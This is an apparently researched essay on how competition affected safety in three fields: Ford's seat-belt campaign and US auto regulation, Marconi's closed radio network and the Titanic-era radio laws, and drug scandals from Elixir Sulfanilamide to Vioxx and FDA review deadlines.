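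The sales figures do not support the slogan either. Ford sold 25.5 percent fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6 percent fewer. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars in a bad year. But Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after it went back to selling style and speed. The cars and the economy also changed, so the figures can't show what either campaign achieved, but they are consistent with safety selling moderately well and styling selling better.

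Ralph Nader, who became the industry's best-known critic, explained Ford's retreat differently. According to Nader, as relayed by Ronan, GM executives feared that talk of collisions would put people off driving and hurt every company's sales, so they complained to senior people at Ford, several of whom had once worked for GM. This is plausible but rests on later accounts rather than a document from the time. If Nader is right, the campaign ended because the dominant company persuaded its rival to stop competing over safety. The market race itself was responsible if Ford's executives were right to blame poor sales. The evidence doesn't settle which mattered more. The 1955 committee report does show that carmakers could also work together against a precaution, and that it took a disagreement between competitors to stop them.

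Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay after Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That figure is almost certainly much too high. It relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, which assumes people would wear them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that customers had used only 1,000 of them. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together did not save 20,000 lives a year until 1999. The fix lag was still long, at about thirteen years from Cornell's findings to the first federal standards, although some states required seat belts sooner.

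### Why buyers could not judge crash safety

Car buyers could hardly learn from experience which cars were safer. They could feel a car's acceleration on a test drive and see its tail fins, but they could not observe how well it protected them until they crashed, and serious crashes are rare for any one driver. In 1956, Americans drove about 16.5 million miles for each traffic death. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would have needed 1,650 years to drive that far.

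In 1956, even an attentive buyer could not tell by looking whether a seat belt was sound. Early that year the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands, which cost between $4.95 and $15.95. Two-thirds of them failed, with broken buckles, torn stitching or ruptured floor brackets. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options on their own cars. A common standard would have helped buyers, but when the American Standards Association considered writing one, the carmakers' trade association objected that it was premature, and the project went no further.

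Many people refused to wear seat belts because they feared being trapped in a burning or sinking car. Cornell's researchers found that only 0.2 percent of cars in injury-producing accidents caught fire, and only 0.3 percent of such accidents involved submersion. A belted driver was also more likely to stay conscious and climb out than an unbelted one.

A company that invests in safety under these conditions has trouble earning the money back. Its customers cannot tell a good belt from a bad one, so a rival can sell a bad one at the same price. Ford responded by spending millions of dollars to explain the danger, but much of the benefit would have gone to other companies that sold belts.

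### Nader, the 1966 Act and the courts

Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars and had chosen not to. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair for a suspension that could make drivers lose control. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and when this became public, the company's president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first standards under it took effect in January 1968.

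Under the Act, a carmaker that fitted a required device no longer had to fear that a rival would leave it out and charge less. Carmakers certify their own models as compliant, whereas new medicines need approval before they can be sold. The Act also required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects discovered after the sale, and a 1974 amendment required them to repair those defects free of charge.

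Courts began to widen carmakers' liability long before federal safety rules. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the driver had been hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer it had sold the car to. New York's highest court held that if careless manufacture would make a product dangerous, the manufacturer also owes that duty to the people it can expect to use the product. Although the ruling helped people whose cars failed, it did much less for people whose cars worked properly but gave them little protection in a collision, because some courts still held in the 1960s that carmakers had no duty to design for crashes. A federal appeals court rejected that view in *Larsen v. General Motors* in 1968.

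*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how a carmaker neglected safety and was penalized for it. Ford rushed the development of the Pinto, a small, cheap car. Its own crash tests at about 20 miles an hour punctured the fuel tank, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car, but Ford sold the Pinto without them. In 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind, and the resulting fire killed the driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

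Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, roughly eight years after the Pinto went on sale. Federal standards and the threat of lawsuits had therefore not prevented the neglect, but they did make it more expensive, and the lawsuit brought the crash tests into open court. Haste alone doesn't explain Ford's decision, because a company can fit a cheap part even on a tight schedule. A wish to save money would have produced the same result even without rivals.

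### Lives saved, and Peltzman's objection

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The annual number grew from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of the total, and energy-absorbing steering columns saved 79,989.

The method works backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's earlier studies found that air bags cut these drivers' risk of death by 25.3 percent, so without air bags there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747, or about 510 deaths. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so removing them as well raises the number to 879. Removing the steering columns, which cut it by 12.1 percent, raises it to 1,000. Together, the three technologies saved about 619 lives for every 381 deaths.

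Kahane's total compares the actual cars with cars that have no safety technology at all, and it includes equipment that companies installed voluntarily or before a standard required it, so it doesn't measure the effect of regulation. The timing does suggest that regulation mattered. In 1967, the last full year before any federal standards, vehicle technology prevented only 1.25 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people in cars and light trucks. By 1979 it prevented almost 11 percent. Annual lives saved grew fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to more than 11,000. State laws that required people to wear seat belts were responsible for much of this increase, so the rules that had the most effect in those years applied to motorists rather than carmakers.

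The estimate also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the technology. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that better-protected drivers are less likely to be badly hurt in a crash, so they may drive faster to save time. The added danger to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists then offsets some of the benefit to people inside the car. He added that buyers would have obtained some of the equipment without a law. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the mandatory devices, but Peltzman found that these two effects cancelled almost all of that benefit.

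Peltzman's most confident result, in a 1975 sentence quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The evidence that drivers took more risks was less direct, and Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the data as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls that a research assistant first failed to find any benefit from the rules, and that further work suggested drivers' behaviour was the reason.

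Other researchers soon tested the result:

- Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had lumped together different kinds of death and used poor proxies for risky driving. With cars and motorcycles treated separately, the same model showed that regulation had reduced deaths.
- Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that reasonable changes to the model greatly altered its result. Their own analysis credited the standards with saving tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.
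- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some riskier driving, but far too little to cancel the benefit of the devices.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no such behaviour.

These studies disagree about whether drivers respond to safer cars, but none supports the claim that drivers' response cancels out all the safety gains. Kahane's annual figures for 1970 to 1979 add up to about 28,800 lives saved, which fits Graham and Garber's "tens of thousands" despite quite different methods. Peltzman's mechanism is still worth taking seriously because it can shift harm from people who bought the protection to people who did not.

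### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 NHTSA, then run by Joan Claybrook, who had worked with Nader, began publishing crash test results for new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, later added its own tests. Buyers could now compare cars' crash protection before choosing one, which had been almost impossible in 1956, and carmakers could advertise a good score without explaining the engineering.

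Companies then began to go beyond what the law required. Kahane lists several voluntary improvements, including changes linked to the government's crash tests that made cars safer for people wearing belts. The list also includes devices that tighten a belt at the start of a crash or let it give slightly under heavy load. By 2002, some manufacturers had installed curtain air bags that open in a rollover, more than a decade before the relevant standard began to phase in. Crash-test ratings don't explain all of these improvements, since a company may also install a device early because it expects a rule or fears a lawsuit. NHTSA's evaluations found that the test-related changes saved lives in cars but did not detect the same effect in light trucks.

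The testers' independence also matters. Carmakers cannot choose a lenient laboratory for these ratings, whereas motorists in some places can choose the garage that inspects their car's emissions. Ratings are less useful against externalities, because buyers have a strong reason to pay for a car that protects their family but a much weaker one to pay for a car that is less likely to kill a pedestrian.

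## Early radio: distress calls and crowded airwaves

Unlike a car's door latch, a ship's radio can work perfectly and still be useless in an emergency. It helps only if other ships are listening, their operators are willing to answer, and no other transmitter drowns out the call. Radio companies could therefore make the sea more dangerous without selling any defective sets. Before 1912, the largest company refused to exchange ordinary messages with ships that used rivals' equipment, and stations of all kinds interfered with one another.

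### Marconi's closed network

Guglielmo Marconi's company made radio equipment, ran shore stations and supplied the operators who worked on its customers' ships. These operators did not exchange ordinary messages with ships that carried another maker's set. The policy made commercial sense because shipowners wanted radios that could reach as many ships and shore stations as possible. Marconi had an early lead in both, so a rival's set, however good, was of little use in mid-Atlantic.

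The company's managers defended the policy in the New York Herald's *Why the Herald stopped wireless Nantucket news* (1904). They thought it unjust to let competitors use an organisation that had cost large sums to build. Their lawyers had advised that, in some countries, agreeing to work with equipment that infringed Marconi's patents would ruin any later lawsuit over the infringement. The managers also argued that different systems could not communicate reliably and that mixing them would cause dangerous interference.

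The technical argument was the weakest. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German wireless equipment. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) recounts that a Marconi station near the Isle of Wight communicated with the ship at first and refused to take a message only after discovering the rival's equipment. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), an official history that takes the Navy's side, says that by 1906 the Navy was using eight different systems and reported that they worked well together.

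Distress calls were an exception. Marconi says in the United States Senate Inquiry's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi* that his company gave them priority before any treaty required it. But the exception did not cover warnings. In 1906 the *Lebanon*, an American government vessel, was looking for a derelict, an abandoned ship drifting in the path of others, to destroy it. The steamer *Vaderland* allegedly refused to share what it knew because the *Lebanon* did not have a Marconi set. According to Hansard (1906), the official record of debates in Parliament, Britain's postmaster general said that he had no information about the incident but that a refusal would ordinarily fit the company's practice. The policy could therefore help cause the kind of emergency for which the company made an exception, because a ship that was not warned about a derelict might hit it.

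Shipowners installed the system even though it put their own ships at risk. The head of a small American radio company told the Senate in 1908 that he was surprised they had not refused. But an owner who switched to a more open system would have lost contact with most of the ships on the route. Marconi's managers claimed in 1904 that every transatlantic liner serving the United States that carried radio used Marconi equipment.

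### Germany, Britain and the Berlin conferences

Howeth explains that Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables and Germany refused to accept a British monopoly in radio as well. After the incident with Prince Henry's ship, the German emperor called an international conference, and nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903. According to an extract from George Codding's 1952 history, published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the head of the German delegation opened by attacking the Marconi company's practices.

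Germany had commercial and military reasons to want an open network. Its main radio manufacturers had recently combined as Telefunken, which supplied the German navy. Friedewald (2000) finds that Telefunken developed its later system as military technology between 1905 and 1908, then used it to break Marconi's monopoly at sea.

At a conference in 1903, seven of the nine countries proposed that shore stations accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy did not join the proposal. A second conference in 1906, with 27 countries, made this duty binding but let governments exempt some shore stations if they provided others open to everyone. It also required every station to give absolute priority to distress calls.

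Communication between ships was more contentious. The British delegation, whose government had a contract with Marconi, offered to accept a duty limited to messages about saving life and property. The Americans wanted the duty to cover all messages. Supporters of the American position later argued that under a narrower rule, the receiving operator could still decide whether a message was urgent. Twenty-one countries signed a separate agreement on ship-to-ship communication. Howeth's copy of the text lacks the signatures of Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal.

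In May 1912, the postmaster general told Parliament that Marconi's company still declined ordinary messages from ships with other systems unless it had an agreement with them. In the same answer, recorded in Hansard's *Wireless Stations*, he confirmed that all the radios on British ships could communicate with other systems. A business deal had already removed some of the barriers in January 1911, when the German companies merged their shipping business into a new firm with Marconi on its board. Papers Past's *Wireless Rivalry Ends* reports that Marconi and German stations would then exchange messages.

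Rivalry between governments could also take away a safety service. In 1904 the German ambassador complained that a Marconi station on the Nantucket lightship, a moored government vessel that marked dangerous shoals, would not communicate with German systems. In response, American officials asked the newspaper that ran the station to remove it. According to the New York Herald, Marconi's company said about forty ships would lose contact with the lightship, and the Cunard Line's American manager warned of a possible calamity.

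### Radio's part in the Titanic disaster

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg at 11:40 p.m. on April 14, 1912, and sank at 2:20 a.m. with the loss of about 1,500 lives. Marconi's policy toward rival systems had almost nothing to do with the disaster. Operators on every system understood the distress call, and ships without Marconi equipment answered, including the Russian steamer *Birma*, about 100 miles away. In a newspaper account reproduced by Encyclopedia Titanica, the *Birma*'s officers later complained that Marconi operators had refused them information after the sinking. Even by that account, the refusal did no harm. Marconi's policy may not explain the refusal either, since the *Baltic*'s operator told the United States Senate Inquiry that he had refused information to all ships.

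The lack of a night radio watch on other ships mattered more. The *Californian* had stopped nearby because of ice, and its only radio operator went to bed at 11:30 p.m., 45 minutes before the first distress call. A second operator on duty would probably have heard it. *Circumstances in Connection with the SS Californian*, part of the report of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, puts the ships no more than eight to ten miles apart and concludes that the *Californian* might have saved many or all of the victims. At its full speed of about 13 knots, the ship would have needed 46 minutes to cover ten miles, plus time to get through the ice. A British government reappraisal in 1992 put the distance at probably 17 to 20 miles and concluded that the *Californian* would have arrived too late even if its officers had responded properly to the *Titanic*'s rockets. The first rockets went up at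 about 12:45 a.m., so hearing the radio call at 12:15 would have given it about half an hour more.

The officers could also have woken their operator. They saw eight white rockets and tried to signal with a lamp, but nobody called him until after 4:30 a.m. The *Californian* was harder to reach because it had only one operator, and it remained so because the officers misjudged the situation.

Marconi told the Senate that shipowners did not like to pay for two operators when they could manage with one, and that most ships had no alarm to wake a sleeping operator. The danger was already known. When the steamer *Prinz Joachim* hit a reef in the Bahamas before dawn in November 1911, six shore stations answered its calls but no ship did. Howeth recounts that its passengers learned that many ships had only one operator, who normally slept from 1:30 to 6 a.m. Owners therefore left a known hazard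 in place to save a small wage, which was $20 a month for the *Californian*'s operator. They also had less reason to pay for a night watch because it mainly protects people on other ships. These motives are enough to explain the owners' decision without a race, and there is no sign that a rival influenced it. The *Californian* and the *Titanic* belonged to the same parent company.

Paid messages also competed with ice warnings for the operators' attention. At 9:40 p.m. the steamer *Mesaba* warned the *Titanic* of heavy pack ice and many large icebergs in its immediate area. The *Titanic*'s operator had been busy since 8 p.m. sending passengers' telegrams through the shore station at Cape Race, Newfoundland. He probably put the warning aside without realising its importance, according to *Account of Ship's Journey across the Atlantic*, another part of the British report. At about 11 p.m. the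 *Californian* tried to report to the *Titanic* that it was surrounded by ice, and received the reply "Keep out". The *Californian* was nearby, and its signal was so strong that the *Titanic*'s operator could not hear Cape Race.

Lee (2014), in *Titanic Lessons for Emergency Radio*, points out that neither warning carried the prefix "MSG", which would have marked it for the captain's attention. Lee blames the Marconi company for not training operators to use the prefix for ice warnings or to put safety messages ahead of routine ones. The company earned money from passengers' telegrams and nothing from safety messages, so it had a financial reason to neglect this training, but no document shows that this was why it did.

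Better handling of these warnings might not have saved the ship. Earlier radio messages had reached the captain, and he and at least three other officers knew they were entering a region of ice. They kept up their speed and relied on the lookouts. The *Titanic* also had lifeboat places for only about half of the people on board, which had nothing to do with radio. Radio did save lives that night. The *Carpathia* was 58 miles away when its operator, who was getting ready for bed, happened to hear the distress call, and the ship came and picked up about 700 survivors.

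### The laws of 1912 and the convention of 1914

The United States helped write the 1906 convention but took more than five years to ratify it. Marconi's American company told senators in 1908 that compulsory communication would amount to taking its property, and the Senate shelved the treaty. A 1910 law required large passenger ships to carry a radio and one skilled operator, but it did not regulate how anyone used the airwaves. Because the other members had withdrawn America's invitation to their next conference, the Senate finally approved the treaty on April 3, 1912, twelve days before the *Titanic* sank.

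Two laws followed that summer. An amendment in July required ships to carry at least two skilled operators and enough backup power to run the radio for four hours. The Radio Act of August 1912, whose text Howeth reprints, required:

- a federal licence for most private transmitters and their operators
- absolute priority for distress calls, with other stations silent unless they were helping
- communication between stations regardless of the system they used, including from ship to ship
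- wavelengths of no more than 200 metres for most amateurs

The Radio Act of 1912 made deliberate interference a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A Senate committee had already approved the bill before the Titanic sank on April 15. The sinking made its passage certain, though it is often given as the reason for the Act.

The first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, signed in London in January 1914, required radios on most seagoing merchant ships with 50 or more people on board and a continuous radio watch on many of the faster passenger ships. It also required lifeboat places for everyone on board and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect, but several countries adopted parts of it on their own.

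### Navies as customers and rivals

Navies influenced both sides of the argument over open communication. The British Admiralty gave Marconi large orders, and Italy signed a fourteen-year contract with the company for all its government departments, which helps explain why both countries resisted compulsory communication in Berlin. The US Navy bought equipment from six other makers for tests in which, according to Waterbury, Marconi refused to compete. The Navy was therefore free to campaign for compulsory communication. It also had a military motive, since merchant ships with working radios could supply it with information.

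The Navy also competed with the companies for the airwaves. In 1906, interference near Boston was so bad that the Navy had to send a torpedo boat to deliver messages to President Roosevelt at sea. The fleet's commander then recommended that the Navy control every coastal station and carry commercial messages itself. This made it plausible for companies to describe safety rules as a government takeover, as a Marconi vice president did in 1908.

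The 1912 Act partly justified their suspicion. It exempted government stations from licensing and barred new commercial shore stations within 15 nautical miles of certain naval ones. Naval operators also caused some of the interference. A congressman who collected complaints in 1910 found cases of government, commercial and amateur operators disrupting one another. The Navy's campaign probably made the sea safer, but its wish for control may have delayed the rules by making them look like an attempt to take over the airwaves.

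### Broadcasting in 1926 and 1927

Congress wrote the 1912 Act mainly for ships and shore stations, before broadcasting to the public existed. The Act required each station to designate its own normal wavelength, within limits, and did not clearly let officials choose that wavelength. In the early 1920s, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover assigned frequencies and hours to broadcasters anyway, and most complied.

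Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had permission to broadcast from its Chicago station for only two hours a week, so it moved the station without authorization to a frequency reserved for Canada. In April 1926 a federal court ruled in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not impose restrictions beyond those in the Radio Act of 1912. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and Hoover stopped assigning frequencies.

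White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)* describes the result as near-chaos. In 1943, the Supreme Court noted that almost 200 new stations had opened between July 1926 and February 1927, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Court wrote. A station that increased its power could reach more listeners until its neighbours did the same, and one that held back alone would be drowned out.

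The Radio Act of February 1927 created a five-member Federal Radio Commission with power to assign frequencies, transmitter power and operating hours according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licence holders did not own their frequencies, though Congress could have chosen to let them. In November 1926 an Illinois court had protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, partly because the *Tribune* had been there first. Courts might have extended such rights case by case, though probably too slowly to help listeners in 1926. The commission also took until November 1928 to complete its main reshuffle of stations.

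This episode is unusually good evidence about coordination because the technology and most of the stations stayed the same when federal control ended. It is weaker evidence about safety because ships used a different wavelength for distress calls, and the interference mainly affected people listening to the radio at home.

### Neglect or missing coordination?

Marconi's refusal to pass on warnings is the clearest case of safety neglect in a market race. Its equipment could communicate with rival systems, and the company could have exempted navigation warnings from the policy, as it did distress calls. It kept the policy to protect its position against competitors. The problem took about ten years to fix, from Prince Henry's voyage to the laws of 1912. The harm per voyage may have been small, but it can't be measured because nobody counted the warnings that operators refused to share.

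Interference was mostly a failure of coordination. A careful operator could avoid needless chatter but could not clear the airwaves for a distress call while dozens of others kept transmitting. Companies were still partly responsible, because several fought the rules that would have solved the problem. "All that we ask is to be let alone," one American firm told Congress in 1910.

The two problems also needed different remedies. Liability might have stopped a company from withholding a derelict ship's position, since the victims of a collision could have shown who knew about it. It would have done little about interference, because a ship whose call went unheard could rarely prove which of many transmitters had drowned it out.

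## Medicines from Elixir Sulfanilamide to fast approval

Harm from a medicine is usually easier to trace than harm from radio interference, because the patient's family knows who made the medicine. Even so, in 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Congress outlawed this in 1938 and tightened the rules in 1962. Since then, drug companies have competed under much stricter rules than carmakers.

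### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs to work against streptococcal infections. Global Health NOW recounts that several companies rushed to sell it as capsules and tablets. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent.

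Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates nationwide. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for AI models, says that nobody tested the elixir for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths a month later. About 350 people took it, and 105 of them died.

When the American Medical Association asked the firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, what was in the elixir, he disclosed the formula but urged the association to keep it confidential, and suggested that other drugs might have caused the deaths (Appalachian History, 2019). He and Watkins reluctantly admitted that they had not tested the elixir for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered 234 gallons. It could seize the product only because the label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain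 alcohol.

Massengill probably didn't know that the solvent was deadly, but a cheap test on a few animals would have shown it, so leaving the hazard in place was neglect. Competition is a plausible reason for the hurry, but no known document shows that the company skipped a test to beat a rival. It may never have considered testing, because the law didn't require it.

A bill for a stronger drug law had stalled in Congress by 1937, and the deaths hastened its passage, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). Drug companies had opposed the bill, according to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medicines regulation*. The 1938 Act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

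### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a huge trial. The US government licensed it the same day, after its advisers deliberated for about two and a half hours. Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, one of five licensed manufacturers.

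About 120,000 children received Cutter doses that contained live virus. According to Paul Offit, a physician who wrote a history of the incident, 51 of these children were paralysed and five died. The virus also spread to relatives and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five.

For the trial, manufacturers had to produce eleven consecutive batches free of live virus, and three laboratories tested each batch. After licensing, the government dropped the requirement for consecutive batches and relied mainly on the companies' own test records. Cutter found live virus in about a third of its batches, threw those away and sold others. It didn't have to report the failures, although they were a sign that its process was unreliable. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had also seen samples of Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys, but the advisers never heard about this.

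Ignorance also contributed. Salk's theory predicted that formaldehyde would kill the virus at a steady rate, but clumps of material shielded some of it, and the standard tests could miss the virus that survived. Other manufacturers also had trouble killing the virus. In 1958 a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay damages, because it had implicitly promised a safe vaccine.

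Rivalry between the five companies explains little of the haste. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had agreed to buy millions of doses before the trial results were out, so the manufacturers already had a customer. Parents and officials wanted the vaccine before summer, when polio was at its worst, and fear of a disease can evidently rush safety precautions as much as fear of a competitor can.

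The government asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine on April 27, a day or so after learning of the first cluster of cases, and the company did so at once. Officials then paused the whole programme, inspected the factories and required better filtration and testing.

### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. Its main advantage over barbiturates, which can easily kill in an overdose, was its supposed safety. But thalidomide damaged the nerves of some long-term users, and a single dose in early pregnancy could stop a baby's limbs from forming. It caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

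Doctors began reporting nerve damage to Grünenthal in 1959. The company played down the reports and resisted a prescription requirement, which would have reduced its sales. It neglected a known hazard, and competition gave it a reason to do so, because its product's advantage depended on being considered safe.

Grünenthal had not tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, although some companies already did this with their own drugs. An ordinary test might still have missed the risk of birth defects, because rats, the usual test animals, turned out to be much less sensitive to thalidomide than humans are. In mid-November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug was causing birth defects. The company withdrew it less than two weeks later, after a newspaper published Lenz's warning.

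The American firm Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate. Each time the 60-day review period was about to end, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the period. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted the FDA about fifty times to hurry the decision, and was still waiting for approval when the German news broke.

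The 1938 law largely spared the United States from thalidomide, but only because Kelsey was stubborn. A more relaxed reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. The law also let Merrell give doctors more than two million tablets for supposed research. *Certified Safe* reports that thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to decide. Companies also had to show in controlled clinical trials that the drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but it became the most expensive part of the law.

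### Vioxx and Celebrex, 1999 to 2004

Premarket approval, which requires a company to get a regulator's permission before selling a product, removes one way to win a race. Unlike a team in the basic race model, a drug company that drops a required trial gains nothing, because it can't sell the drug. It can still compete by choosing favourable comparisons, publishing selectively or pressing the regulator to hurry.

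Celebrex and Vioxx were painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Celebrex, which Searle developed and Pfizer helped to sell, won approval at the end of 1998. Merck's Vioxx followed in May 1999. The makers of each drug then ran large trials to show that it prevented ulcers. The main article on the Celebrex trials reported only six months of results, although the trials had lasted longer and the full data showed no clear advantage.

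Merck's trial, called VIGOR, compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx halved the number of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. In March 2000, Merck's head of research wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". The article that Merck's researchers published that November left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. This was possible, but to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

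Merck could have run a trial specifically to measure the heart risk. *The New York Times* reported in 2004 that executives had considered one in May 2000, and that a slide for their meeting stated there was "no compelling marketing need" for it. The slide is strong evidence that commercial considerations influenced a safety decision, but weaker evidence that competition did, because a company with no rival would also want to protect a drug that earned billions of dollars.

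Merck added a warning about heart attacks to the Vioxx label in April 2002. It withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after a trial on preventing colon polyps found that Vioxx roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken it.

| Measure | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Cutter vaccine | Thalidomide | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
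| Harm per unit of exposure | About 30 deaths per 100 users | About 1 child paralysed per 2,400 who received live virus | Unknown, because nobody counted the women who took it in early pregnancy | About 7 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 users a year |
| Fix lag | A few weeks from the first reports of deaths | Days from the first reports of paralysis, but months from Cutter's failed batches | About two years for nerve damage, under two weeks for birth defects | Four and a half years |
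| Who bore the harm | Patients, including 34 children | Vaccinated children, their relatives and neighbours | Users and their unborn children | Patients, many with arthritis |
| Disclosure | The owner asked for secrecy about the formula | Cutter did not report its failed batches | Grünenthal played down nerve damage | Merck published most of the heart attacks but blamed them on the comparison |
| What ended the neglect | Doctors' reports and FDA seizures | Doctors' reports and a government request | A paediatrician's warning and a newspaper | Another of Merck's own trials |

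Vioxx had the longest fix lag of these episodes even though it was subject to the strictest rules, partly because the illness it caused was already common. A doctor is less likely to suspect a drug when an older patient with arthritis has a heart attack than when several babies are born with missing limbs.

### Deadlines for the regulator

By the 1980s, patients and companies were complaining that the FDA took too long. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

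Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked in 2008 whether the deadlines had affected safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, they examined new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950. After 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. The researchers compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
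|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Few drugs had such problems, so the intervals are wide and the true effect could be small or very large. FDA officials replied that the link disappeared when they corrected errors in the data. The researchers revised their data and still found a link, as KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that July.

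Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) continued the dispute with a second study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Using data over a longer period, they again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspect that reviewers run out of time to settle label warnings and risk-management plans, which come at the end of a review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (the last two had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply) objected that the analysis contained errors and left out obvious confounding factors. With cleaner data, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

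Drugs with ambiguous evidence may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later, which could confound the comparison. That would not easily explain why drugs approved after their deadlines had fewer problems than those approved just before, but the data do not settle whether deadlines made approvals less safe. Vioxx is a poor example of the effect. The FDA approved it just before its six-month deadline, but the VIGOR trial had barely begun, so its results would not have been available even if the review had taken slightly longer.

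### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one or two months. The usual target is ten months, or six for drugs that may improve the treatment of a serious disease, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* (2026). Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, valued a voucher at more than $100 million.

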